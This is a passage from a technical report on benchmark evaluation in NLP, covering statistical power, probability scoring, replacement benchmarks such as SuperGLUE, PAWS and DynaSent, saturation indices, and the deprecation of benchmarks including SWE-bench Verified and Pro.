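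Selecting examples from an existing test set does not add evidence to a comparison of two models. Suppose they disagree on 100 of MRPC's 1,725 pairs and the new model is right on 64 of those. Dropping the other 1,625 pairs would change the scores to 64% and 36%, a gap of 28 points instead of 1.6. But McNemar's statistic is 7.84 in both cases, because it uses only the disagreements.

Weighting examples unequally can change the result, but it also changes what the score measures. *How Robust are Model Rankings* (Mishra and Arunkumar, 2021) weighted examples by difficulty, and the ranking of its ten models changed. A team that chose the weights after seeing the results could favour its own model. Item response theory is therefore more useful for deciding which new examples to collect than for repairing the current test sets, where the best models make few errors.

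### Scoring probabilities

Accuracy records only whether an answer is right. A classifier that gives the correct label a probability of 51% gets the same credit as one that gives it 99%. Researchers can instead use the probability as the score. The earlier sample-size formula still applies, with the variance of the difference on a single example, $\sigma^2$, in place of the disagreement rate:

$$n\approx\frac{7.85\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

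If a new model raises the probability of the correct label by one percentage point on average, with a standard deviation of ten points across sentences, detecting the change would take about 785 sentences, fewer than half of SST-2's test set. Differences in probability tend to vary less than differences in accuracy because probabilities usually change by small amounts, while a right-or-wrong score moves by 100 points whenever the answer changes. The average difference may also be smaller, however, so how many fewer sentences are needed has to be measured for each benchmark.

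Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, measured a related benefit in language models during training. They define signal as the largest difference between any two models' scores, divided by the average score. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few saved versions, divided by its average. They compared the usual scores with bits per byte, which is the negative logarithm of the correct answer's probability, divided by the answer's length in bytes. For models with one billion weights, switching to bits per byte raised the ratio of signal to noise from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a set of programming problems.

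They also tested whether small models could predict which of two training datasets would produce the better large model. On MBPP, the prediction was right 68.3% of the time with the usual score and 95.3% with bits per byte. Using bits per byte improved predictions on 90% of the benchmarks. The largest improvements came on tasks that were too hard for the small models to do at all, whereas SST-2 is too easy.

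Smaller test sets sometimes worked better in these experiments. When Heineman and colleagues kept only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratios, predictions were right 2.6 points more often than with the full benchmark. Half of the 20 subjects with many label errors were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. Noise here means variation between stages of training and leaves out the chance that another sample of questions would have favoured a different model, so these results do not undermine the case for larger test sets.

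Probabilities also measure confidence, which accuracy ignores. Two models can give the same answers and still get different probability scores, and rescaling a model's probabilities can change its score without changing any of its answers. A gain in probability is therefore not evidence that a model classifies more sentences correctly.

Logarithmic scores are especially sensitive to wrong labels because they heavily penalize confident answers that don't match the label. Suppose two models judge every SST-2 sentence correctly, one with 99.9% confidence and the other with 90%. The more confident model gets the better average score only if fewer than about 2.2% of the labels are wrong. For 2.2% of the sentences in the sample that Nangia and Bowman tested, a majority of workers rejected the label. Researchers who want to use logarithmic scores on SST-2 should therefore correct its labels first.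 Averaging the probabilities that each model assigns to the labels is safer, because the more confident model then scores higher as long as most labels are right.

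## Replacement benchmarks and how long they lasted

Researchers can build a harder benchmark instead of repairing a saturated one. GLUE's developers did so a little over a year after releasing GLUE. By early July 2019, the best model scored 88.4 on GLUE, 1.3 points above Nangia and Bowman's estimate of human performance, and models outperformed people on four of the nine tasks.

### SuperGLUE

*SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) kept GLUE's format of several tasks and one average score but chose the tasks for their difficulty. Wang and colleagues asked other researchers for proposals and received about 30. A task had to be too hard for the best existing systems but solvable by most college-educated English speakers. It also needed public training data, a fairly simple format, a licence that allowed redistribution, and a score that a program could compute. Wang and colleagues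 then tested BERT and a group of crowdworkers on the remaining candidates. They dropped tasks that people could not do without long training and tasks that BERT already did nearly as well as people. The table lists some of the dropped tasks.

| Rejected task | Score | BERT | Humans |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| PAWS (paraphrase) | accuracy | 91.9 | 84 |
| Quora Insincere Questions | F1 | 67.2 | 66.7 |
| GAP (pronouns) | F1 | 91.0 | 94.9 |
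| Query Well-Formedness | accuracy | 82.3 | 88.4 |
| Ultrafine Entity Typing | F1 | 55.0 | 60.2 |

Bowman and Dahl later wrote that the project had to exclude most submissions because BERT already matched or beat a majority vote of crowdworkers. But the original paper also attributes many rejections to licences and awkward formats. However, it names rejected tasks only where their creators agreed, and Bowman worked on both papers, so the named cases may understate how often BERT matched or beat the crowdworkers.

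SuperGLUE's final selection has eight tasks, two of them adapted from GLUE. None tests paraphrase or sentiment, so SuperGLUE replaced GLUE as a whole but included no replacement for MRPC or SST-2.

When SuperGLUE was released, the best version of BERT averaged 71.5 and people averaged 89.8. That 18-point gap closed in less than two years. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) noted in *Dynabench* that by April 2021 a model ranked above the human baseline at the top of the leaderboard. Bowman and Dahl described all eight tasks as effectively saturated.

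SuperGLUE also had GLUE's problem with small test sets. COPA has 500 test examples, CommitmentBank (a test of what a speaker believes) has 250, and the pronoun test WSC has 146. According to the agreement regression, two models with about 90% accuracy on WSC would have to differ by about seven points, or ten sentences, for a comparison to have 80% power. SuperGLUE's harder tasks had restored room for improvement, but WSC could reliably detect only large improvements.

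### PAWS

The closest substitute for MRPC is PAWS (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019), a dataset of sentence pairs that use nearly the same words but may differ in meaning, such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?". Such pairs are rare in ordinary data. About 1,000 of the roughly 400,000 Quora question pairs contain exactly the same words, and 80% of those are paraphrases. A model trained on the Quora data can therefore do well by treating shared words as shared meaning.

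Zhang and colleagues made their sentence pairs with two programs. The first swapped words of the same type within a sentence, such as two place names or two adjectives, and kept the result if a language model rated it as fluent. Most of these pairs were not paraphrases, so the second program balanced them by translating sentences into German and back, which usually changed the word order but kept the meaning. Five people judged each pair, and Zhang and colleagues kept only pairs on which at least four agreed.

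BERT trained on Quora questions scored 90.5% on ordinary Quora pairs and 33.5% on the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. Only about 31% of those PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so a program that always answered "paraphrase" would have done almost as well. When Zhang and colleagues added about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data, BERT rose to 85.0% on PAWS without losing accuracy on the ordinary pairs. Most of the gap therefore came from BERT's training data. A simple model that ignores word order stayed at 30%, so PAWS separated models that can use word order from those that cannot.

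The larger part of PAWS, built from Wikipedia sentences, has 8,000 test pairs. BERT reached 91.9% on it in the paper that introduced the dataset, and SuperGLUE's developers rejected PAWS the same year because their crowdworkers scored only 84%. That comparison probably made PAWS look more saturated than it was. If the PAWS human baseline used 100 examples, as SuperGLUE's usually did, the 95% confidence interval for 84% would be roughly 77% to 91%. The people who labelled PAWS individually matched the majority label on 97.5% of the word-swapped Wikipedia pairs that Zhang and colleagues kept, although each person's vote counted towards that majority.

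PAWS is better than MRPC at detecting small gains, but by less than its size suggests. In one comparison, BERT made 687 errors on the Wikipedia test set, and a very different model, DIIN, got 280 of those pairs right. If DIIN made about as many errors overall, the two models disagreed on about 7% of pairs, which gives a minimum detectable effect (MDE) of 0.8 points. That is about half of MRPC's 1.62 but still above the average gain of 0.63 points that papers claimed on MRPC. PAWS also covers only pairs with heavily overlapping vocabulary, so a high score is no evidence that a model can recognize a paraphrase that uses different words.

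### DynaSent

Potts and colleagues designed the sentiment benchmark DynaSent to grow whenever models caught up with it. It adds a neutral class to positive and negative, and its first two rounds contain 121,634 sentences, each judged by five people.

Round 1 uses real sentences from Yelp reviews. Potts and colleagues trained a version of RoBERTa on existing sentiment data and used it to find sentences it was likely to misclassify. Half of the sentences they collected came from one-star reviews that the model classified as positive or five-star reviews that it classified as negative. People then labelled the sentences, and in 47% of cases they gave a positive, negative or neutral label that differed from the model's. For the test set, Potts and colleagues chose 3,600 sentences on which at least four of five people agreed and the model scored exactly at chance.

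For Round 2, they retrained the model with the Round 1 data and asked crowdworkers to edit review sentences so that the new model would misclassify them. This was harder, and workers succeeded about 19% of the time. The Round 2 test set has 720 sentences, again selected so that the current model scored at chance.

Potts and colleagues estimated human performance by scoring individual people against the majority label. They suggested treating a round as solved when a model reaches a comparable score. The table uses macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three classes. The 2025 scores come from *ELECTRA and GPT-4o* (Beno, 2025), where "fine-tuned" means trained on a mixture of DynaSent and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

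| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Model used to select the test set (2020) | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| RoBERTa retrained with Round 1 data (2020) | 81.4 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4o without fine-tuning (2025) | 81.0 | 80.1 |
| ELECTRA-large, fine-tuned (2025) | 86.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned (2025) | 90.6 | 89.0 |
| Human estimate (2020) | 88.0 | 90.0 |

By this rule, a model had solved Round 1 by January 2025. On Round 2, GPT-4o was one point short, less than the standard error of about 1.2 points for a score on 720 sentences. The human estimates are conservative, since nearly half the people who labelled Round 1 never disagreed with the majority, so models may still have room to improve beyond them.

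DynaSent restored headroom but did not let researchers detect smaller gains. At 90% accuracy, the agreement regression gives an MDE of about 1.2 points for Round 1, slightly more than SST-2's 1.0, although Round 1 has twice as many sentences. The MDE is larger because models make more mistakes on DynaSent and so disagree more. On Round 2, the MDE is about 3 points. These values are rough because the regression comes from two-way tasks.

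Potts and colleagues collected new labels for the Stanford Sentiment Treebank's validation set, which can be used to check the labels in SST-2. Of the 872 sentences in SST-2's validation set, 726 kept their labels, seven switched between positive and negative, and the other 139 came out as neutral, mixed or without a majority. If the test set is similar, about 0.8% of its labels are reversed. Headroom on SST-2 falls to the minimum detectable effect when 1.2% of labels are wrong, and counting only a few of the 139 doubtful sentences as errors would bring the error rate to that level.

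### Selecting examples that fool a model

DynaSent was built through adversarial collection, in which researchers keep examples that a chosen model, the adversary, gets wrong. They can filter existing examples or ask people to write new ones while the adversary responds. For Round 2 of DynaSent, workers wrote new examples on Dynabench, a website that shows them at once whether the model got an example wrong. Other people check that the example makes sense. Dynabench opened with four tasks, and its models failed on 33% to 44% of all examples submitted.

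Bowman and Dahl object that such a test rewards models for being different from the adversary, whether or not they are better. Suppose the adversary is right on 90% of 10,000 sentences, and the benchmark consists of the 1,000 it gets wrong. A new model gets 94% of the full set right, but its 600 errors all fall among those 1,000, so it scores 40% on the benchmark. Another model gets only 80% of the full set right, with errors unrelated to the adversary's, and scores 80%. The worse model scores higher because most of its mistakes are on sentences that the benchmark leaves out. A team could exploit this by pretraining on different data from the adversary's, so that its model makes different mistakes.

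They also argue that selection can remove whole kinds of language that the adversary handles well but another model might fail on. Alongside an ordinary test set, they would still allow occasional adversarial competitions in which people try to break several systems and compare how hard each one is to fool.

Kiela and colleagues concede one part of this criticism, that nobody can put future models in the loop, and call it "very valid". They propose using several different models together as the adversary, assuming that strong models now have similar weaknesses. They also recommend testing on every earlier round and on good ordinary test sets, so that a model cannot lead merely by avoiding the latest adversary's mistakes. In Adversarial NLI (ANLI), an earlier dataset built this way, they saw no dramatic differences between models.

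Later evidence mostly supports the objection, at least for filtering. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered four datasets with each of 18 models as the adversary. They trained many weak classifiers on the adversary's internal representation of the text and removed examples that most of the classifiers got right. Stronger adversaries left harder examples for nearly every model, as intended. But the models' ranking depended on which adversary was used, and scores fell most for models built on the same pretrained network as the adversary. The filter also kept a disproportionate number of examples on which human annotators had disagreed.

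Some of the reshuffling was probably due to chance. Most models had scored between 80% and 90% on MNLI, but none passed 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary, and guessing would give 33%. When scores are within a few points of each other, a handful of examples can change the ranking. Stronger models still tended to rank higher on the two commonsense datasets, which were already harder before filtering. Phang and colleagues also found signs that the models used as adversaries to build ANLI did disproportionately badly on it, but they had too few such datasets to draw a firm conclusion about examples written by people.

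DynaSent avoids disputed labels by requiring four of five people to agree. However, it is biased against RoBERTa, because both models used as adversaries to build it were versions of RoBERTa. Comparing ELECTRA with GPT-4o on DynaSent is therefore fairer than comparing either model with RoBERTa.

Adversarial collection also costs more as models improve. Kiela and colleagues put the price of an ANLI example at about $1.00, compared with $0.50 and $0.64 for examples from two ordinary datasets of the same kind. In ANLI's later rounds, crowdworkers fooled the model less than one time in ten.

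### Bowman and Dahl's criteria

Instead of selecting examples by what a model gets wrong, Bowman and Dahl propose four requirements for an ordinary test set:

1. A good score should mean that a model does the task well across the full range of language in its domain. A clear gain should carry over to any other reasonable test of the same task.
2. The labels should be correct, and the test should either leave out ambiguous examples or score them in a way that allows for several answers.
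3. The test should have enough statistical power to detect any difference that matters.
4. The test should not favour models with harmful social biases.

Bowman and Dahl believed in 2021 that no benchmark for a difficult, broad language task met all four of their criteria. Each replacement described here meets some of them. PAWS and DynaSent have carefully checked labels, but PAWS covers a narrow kind of pair and DynaSent's Round 2 is small. SuperGLUE requires teams to run a test for gender bias, yet according to Bowman and Dahl, most papers that reported SuperGLUE scores left out the result.

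Meeting the third requirement on an easy task is expensive. Bowman and Dahl estimated that 500,000 examples with ten labels each would cost over $1 million at $15 an hour, under optimistic assumptions about how fast annotators work. They suggest weighing this cost against the research time and computing that teams waste when they cannot measure progress.

### MMLU, GPQA and the lifetimes of benchmarks

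As language models became more general, developers moved from collections like SuperGLUE to examinations. MMLU (2020) covers dozens of academic and professional subjects, and GPQA (2023) asks graduate-level science questions. Both have since become saturated. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) describes MMLU as "effectively solved by frontier models". *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, says GPQA lasted remarkably long but calls it "clearly saturated", along with many other tests in science, mathematics and coding.

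The table compares how long these benchmarks lasted, with MRPC and SST-2 for reference. "At most" means the source shows that a benchmark was saturated by a certain date, but not when it became saturated.

| Benchmark | Released | Sign of saturation | Time |
|---|---:|---|---|
| MRPC | 2005 | BERT above human vote, 2019 | 14 years |
| SST-2 | 2013 | Vega v1 above human vote, by January 2022 | about 8 years |
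| GLUE | 2018 | best average above human average, by July 2019 | just over a year |
| PAWS | 2019 | BERT above SuperGLUE's crowdworkers, 2019 | months |
| SuperGLUE | 2019 | model at top of leaderboard, by April 2021 | under 2 years |
| MMLU | 2020 | "effectively solved", by February 2026 | at most 5½ years |
| DynaSent Round 1 | 2020 | GPT-4o above human estimate, by January 2025 | at most 4 years |
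| GPQA | 2023 | "clearly saturated", by May 2026 | at most 2½ years |

MRPC and SST-2 lasted far longer than the benchmarks that followed. Ruder (2021), in *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking*, found the same contrast elsewhere: models took more than 15 years to outperform people on the digit-recognition set MNIST and the speech benchmark Switchboard, but about one year on GLUE and SQuAD 2.0. MRPC and SST-2 probably lasted so long more because large pretrained models did not exist for most of that time than because of how the datasets were designed.

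El Filali and Bedar write that the life of a benchmark has shrunk from years to months. These cases do not clearly support this. GLUE lasted about a year, when progress was slower, and GPQA may have lasted more than two. The comparison is loose, however, because models can pass a crowdworker baseline while a benchmark still distinguishes the best of them.

### Difficulty and size

Benchmark designers often try to make a test last longer by making it harder. El Filali and Bedar, drawing on advice from Ofir Press, who created the software benchmark SWE-bench, say that a test is already obsolete if the best model scores 80% at launch. They recommend a starting score between 0.1% and 10%. The 80% rule is too strict for a well-labelled test of reasonable size. The retrained RoBERTa scored 81.4 on DynaSent's Round 1 at launch, 6.6 points below the human estimate. That gap was about four times the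 smallest gain the test could detect, so researchers could still measure several steps of progress.

A harder test can still need far fewer examples. By the earlier rule of thumb for sample sizes, detecting a 10% reduction in a model's errors takes about 800 examples at 50% accuracy and about 25,000 at 97%.

Hard examples are expensive. Epoch AI argues that new reasoning tests will have to give up at least one convenience of the old format: text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading, or experts who can outperform the models. It expects all these approaches to take more time and money. In one test, its staff laid out the parts of an IKEA kit and asked models at which step in the manual each part first appears. A person could probably do this in under half an hour, but top models got about 40% right in May 2026. Epoch AI has also collected unsolved mathematics problems, which have no human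 solutions to compare with. It acknowledges that such problems may not suit a simple accuracy score and treats each one as a case study.

When each task costs more, benchmark developers can afford fewer of them, so even a benchmark that is far from saturated may be too small to compare similar models. SudoBench is a current example, since its 45 paired scenarios can reliably reveal only very large differences between agents.

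## Measuring saturation and deciding when to retire a benchmark

The benchmark lifetimes compared above depend on different signs of saturation: for PAWS, a model scoring above a group of crowdworkers, and for GPQA, a judgement published in a newsletter. To decide consistently when to retire benchmarks, researchers need to measure saturation the same way for all of them, and someone has to act on the result.

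In their 2022 survey, *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Simon Ott and colleagues found that saturation was common and that scores on popular benchmarks often rise quickly after release and then level off. They did not set a numerical criterion for saturation. Two groups proposed numerical measures in 2026.

### A saturation index

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the benchmark's ceiling. If the scores are that close but not near the ceiling, the benchmark is stagnant, and a new kind of model may still score clearly higher. Models outscoring humans is not enough to make a benchmark saturated.

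The index compares the best model's score, $s_1$, with the fifth-best model's, $s_5$. It divides the gap by its standard error and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1:

$$R=\frac{s_1-s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}},\qquad S=e^{-R^2}.$$

If the five models tie, $S$ is 1. As the gap grows relative to the standard error, $S$ falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation very low when $S$ is below 0.01, low from 0.01 to 0.3, moderate from 0.3 to 0.7, high from 0.7 to 0.9, and very high at 0.9 or more.

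The effective number of examples, $n_{\text{eff}}$, is by default the square root of the actual number, so a test set of 10,000 examples counts as 100. Akhtar and colleagues chose this because their test sets range from a few dozen examples to several hundred thousand, and they did not want the largest to dominate the results.

The choice greatly affects the result on SST-2. Suppose the best model scores 97.2%, as in May 2020, and the fifth-best scores 96.5%, a figure chosen for illustration. With an effective sample size of $\sqrt{1{,}821}\approx 43$ sentences, the standard error of the gap is 3.8 points and the index is 0.97 (very high saturation). With all 1,821 sentences, the standard error is 0.58 points and the index is 0.23 (low saturation).

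The table repeats the comparison for five benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues use as examples. MATH-500 contains competition mathematics problems, LiveBench is a regularly updated general test, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and Humanity's Last Exam contains very hard questions from experts. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

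| Benchmark | Examples | Gap, first to fifth (points) | Default index | Index with full $n$ | Gap in standard errors, full $n$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.6 |
| SST-2 (illustrative) | 1,821 | 0.7 | 0.97 | 0.23 | 1.2 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 | 1.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | under 0.01 | 2.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | under 0.01 | 4.2 |
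| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | under 0.01 | 8.7 |

The default index classifies benchmarks as saturated too readily. On LiveCodeBench, the first and fifth models differ significantly, by 2.9 ordinary standard errors, yet the index is in the high range. On SST-2, the index would fall below 0.7 only if the fifth model trailed the first by more than 2.5 points, a gap that a paired comparison would almost always detect.

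Using the full $n$ creates the opposite problem unless the bands change too. Among five equally accurate models with independent errors, chance alone would separate first from fifth by about 1.6 standard errors on average. That gap gives an index of 0.07, or "low saturation", although no real difference exists.

The index also doesn't account for pairing, so it usually overstates the standard error. With the disagreement rate that the agreement regression predicts, the standard error in the SST-2 example falls from 0.58 to 0.39 points and the full-$n$ index falls from 0.23 to 0.04. The gap is then 1.8 standard errors, which still isn't significant at the 0.05 level.

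Akhtar and colleagues tested how much their choices affected the index. The default and full-$n$ versions rank their 60 benchmarks similarly (correlation 0.92) but put only 18.3% of them in the same band. The index is therefore more reliable for ranking benchmarks by how tightly their top scores cluster than for deciding whether a benchmark is saturated.

The index also doesn't measure headroom. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so whenever the top five scores are close together, they are automatically close to this "ceiling". The index therefore tests only the first of their two conditions. LiveBench has an index of 0.99 although its best models score only about 79%, and Akhtar and colleagues attribute this to stagnation. For SST-2, the index would be the same whether the best model's remaining errors were real mistakes or wrong labels.

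### Results for 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues took most of their 60 benchmarks from reports that major AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. The 60 include GLUE and SuperGLUE, each counted as one benchmark. On the default index, 29 benchmarks score at least 0.7, and 14 of them score at least 0.9. The 29 include LiveCodeBench, which can still separate its first model from its fifth, and LiveBench, where scores could still rise a lot. The 29 are therefore better understood as benchmarks whose top scores are tightly bunched.

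Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated. The share with an index of at least 0.7 was 42.9% among benchmarks released in the previous two years and 54.5% among those more than five years old, and the average index rose from 0.51 to 0.60. This increase was not statistically significant, but age and test set size were the most consistent predictors in a regression on many properties. That regression explains 88% of the variation in the index, but it has many predictors for only 60 benchmarks, so it may overfit. Saturation probably increases with age, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests, because the abstract omits that the increase was not significant.

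Larger test sets had lower saturation, partly because the formula includes the number of examples. If SST-2 had 16 times as many sentences and the models' scores stayed the same, the default index would fall from 0.97 to 0.87. The formula is right to include size, because larger test sets separate models better, but this means the correlation between size and saturation is not independent evidence that large benchmarks last longer.

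The study offers weak evidence for its claim that keeping test data private does not prevent saturation, because it compares 56 public benchmarks with only four private ones. Even if all 29 saturated benchmarks had been public, Fisher's exact test would give p = 0.11, so the comparison had almost no chance of detecting a benefit from privacy, even if one exists. Private test sets still protect against training on the answers, whether or not they prevent saturation.

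Benchmarks written or selected by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks, remained unsaturated after years of use. Crowdsourced benchmarks were more saturated, but they were also older on average, so the effect of expert work is hard to isolate. Experts also tend to write harder questions, and difficulty alone could explain the difference.

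Several other explanations had little support. Multiple-choice benchmarks were about as saturated as those with open-ended answers. English-only benchmarks were more saturated than multilingual ones, but they were also older, averaging 48.9 months compared with 32.9. Frequently cited benchmarks were more saturated too, but after adjustment for age the correlation was only 0.22 and not significant (p = 0.12).

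Akhtar and colleagues recommend that developers decide under what conditions they will revise, expand or retire a benchmark while they are designing it. They also point out that saturation can be good news if models have mastered the task. SST-2's top scores are not enough to show mastery, because models with high scores often failed simple negation tests.

### The Benchmark Health Index

*Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rates benchmarks on three qualities and gives them nearly equal weight. It uses 158 benchmarks from the technical reports of 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026.

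- *Discrimination* combines two things: the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than a small threshold, and the spread of scores after dropping the top and bottom tenth.
- *Anti-saturation* is mainly the distance from the average score to 100%, with more capable models counting for more. One fifth of it comes from extending the recent trend in scores 30 days into the future.
- *Impact* depends on how many models reported a score on the benchmark, again with more capable models counting for more.

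To avoid circular reasoning, Zhu and colleagues estimate how capable each model is from its results on all the other benchmarks.

Humanity's Last Exam ranks first with a score of 0.68, MMLU-Pro is 57th with 0.39, and GSM8K is 140th with 0.22. As a check, Zhu and colleagues compared seven benchmarks widely regarded as saturated, which average 0.225, with five that developers still use for their best models, which average 0.605. They describe this agreement as face validity, not proof. Some of the agreement is built in, because they chose the second group from benchmarks that still appear in recent reports, and appearing in those reports raises a benchmark's impact score.

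Unlike the index of Akhtar and colleagues, this index measures headroom. But it ignores the size of the test set, because it sets the threshold for a real difference between two models at 2% of the range of observed scores. If models on SST-2 scored from 90% to 98%, the threshold would be 0.16 points, and a lead of three sentences out of 1,821 would count as a real difference. The minimum detectable effect (MDE) on SST-2 is more than six times that threshold.

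It also measures headroom as the distance from 100%, so wrong labels and unsolvable questions can make a benchmark look healthier than it is. A popular benchmark can rank high even when it is nearly solved. AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, ranks 16th of the 158 largely because 61 models report a result on it, even though their weighted average score is about 89%.

Both indices are useful for screening many benchmarks quickly. For a single comparison, such as two classifiers on SST-2, a researcher learns more from the MDE and the number of errors a better model could still correct.

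### Criteria for deprecation

Low statistical power is only one reason to stop using a benchmark. San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, list seven:

| Criterion | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Scores are so close to the ceiling that further gains reveal little | MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval |
| Contamination | Models have memorized test data | leaked test questions |
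| Statistical bias | Unbalanced classes let a model score well without the intended skill | a test for rare anomalies on which "normal" is nearly always right |
| High annotation error rate | Too many official answers are wrong | MMLU's virology questions, 57% of which had errors in one audit |
| Task obsolescence | The task no longer matters, or models have solved it | unscrambling letters as a test of reasoning models |
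| Invalidated assumptions | A simplification no longer matches how people use models | finding one fact in a long text, when real uses require several |
| Semantic drift | The meaning of the task or its labels has changed | words whose associations shift over time |

San Joaquin and colleagues do not claim that every benchmark in their examples should be retired. They consider numerical thresholds beyond the scope of their paper and compare their criteria to case law, where courts gradually settle what a rule means through precedent. Without thresholds, two people could apply the saturation criterion to SST-2 and reach opposite conclusions. Comparing headroom with the minimum detectable effect (MDE) would make that criterion more precise.

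Deprecation in their sense means no longer using a benchmark to evaluate current or future models at all, except for authorized purposes such as research and archiving. This goes further than retirement as this report uses the term, which rules out only comparisons between models.

Developers can also partly deprecate a benchmark by fixing or removing the faulty parts and publishing the result as a new version. San Joaquin and colleagues suggest this for contamination and statistical bias, since developers can often delete leaked examples or rebalance the classes. For example, they could balance MRPC's classes by dropping some of the equivalent pairs, which make up 68% of the total, but this would shrink an already small test set. Obsolete tasks and invalidated assumptions usually call for full deprecation. For wrong labels, the choice depends on how many there are and whether someone can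 correct them.

San Joaquin and colleagues do not say which level suits a saturated benchmark. The right level presumably depends on whether models can still improve on it, since a larger test set is useful only if they can.

### How deprecation would work

San Joaquin and colleagues divide the process into three steps, starting with assessment. Whoever is responsible for the benchmark regularly checks it against the criteria by following top scores, reading published criticism and asking users for feedback. Independent experts should review the decision, and the benchmark's developers should be able to appeal. An appeal needs a named contact and a deadline, and the developers can use it to propose partial instead of full deprecation.

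The second step is a written report that gives the reasons and evidence, the affected version, the date deprecation takes effect, any recommended alternative, and guidance on interpreting earlier results. The paper includes two sample reports for SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repair tasks, which describe real flaws in the benchmark but use invented decisions and dates. One states that scores on the original version are no longer valid for comparison and recommends SWE-bench Verified.

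The third step is to notify the benchmark's users. A notice should appear where people originally found the benchmark, much as journals mark retracted articles. Version numbers should show which form of the benchmark a score belongs to, and organizations that rely heavily on the benchmark should hear about the change directly.

The benchmark's developers know it best, so they are the natural people to do all this. But they may want to protect their earlier work, and companies have little reason to abandon a test that favours their models. Some benchmarks also have no active maintainer. San Joaquin and colleagues would therefore let government agencies, industry bodies and public-interest groups deprecate a benchmark as well. In one of their scenarios, a research group has run out of money and does not answer a safety institute's request. The institute waits for a fixed period, then adds the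 benchmark to its own list.

They suggest that the European Union's AI Office could keep such a list for tests of dangerous capabilities, including those related to biological weapons. Regulators could then discourage developers from relying on deprecated tests. For ordinary research models, conferences are the most plausible enforcers, and they could ask authors not to base claims on deprecated benchmarks. This would suit MRPC and SST-2 better than government action, because misusing them leads to weak research claims rather than dangerous products.

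### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI's retirement of SWE-bench Verified is one of the best documented. OpenAI assembled this set of 500 software-repair tasks in 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench. A model passes a task if its code change passes tests the model cannot see. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and advised other developers to stop too.

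The first reason was faulty tests. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found that 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible. For instance, some tests required a specific function name or checked for features that the task description never mentioned.

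The second reason was contamination. OpenAI used one model to question three others about the tasks, and each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. The tasks come from public code repositories, which many model developers use as training data.

About 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark, are flawed. If no model could properly pass any of them, the ceiling would be 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the best score. Wang's rule of thumb gives an MDE of about 4.9 points at the best score, for one attempt per task. SWE-bench Verified therefore probably had too little headroom left to compare the top models reliably, although OpenAI did not mention test size among its reasons. The true ceiling is uncertain because the audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed.

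OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then withdrew that advice less than five months later. Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026) dates the withdrawal to July 8, 2026. Scores on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In two reviews described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents supervised by a researcher identified 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and human engineers identified 249 (34.1%).

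OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks overall are broken. If so, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of them, which means the flaws do not simply lower scores. Some tests check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. A benchmark like this can misrank models in either direction, and adding more tasks of the same kind would not solve the problem.

This time, as The Decoder noted, OpenAI recommended no specific replacement. OpenAI called instead for benchmarks that experienced software developers write specifically for testing models. The episode suggests that a replacement benchmark needs as careful an audit as the one it replaces before researchers move to it.

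Other organizations may not have followed OpenAI. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page still lists the benchmark but labels it "Flawed". This keeps old results accessible while warning readers about them, and may be a sensible compromise for benchmarks with a long history.

### The Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard ran openly available models through the same tests under the same conditions. It covered about 11,000 models in two years, according to Fourrier, a Hugging Face researcher who worked on it. In 2024, Hugging Face replaced the original tests with harder ones because scores were leveling off, as it announced in *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*. It kept the old results available in an *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive*.

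The whole leaderboard had closed by March 2025, when burtenshaw described it on Hugging Face's site as "completed, retired, dead" and listed other leaderboards to follow. The 2024 change of tests is a better precedent than the closure for retiring a saturated benchmark, because closing a leaderboard ends one public ranking but doesn't stop researchers from using its tests in their own papers.

### Leaving benchmarks out of model reports

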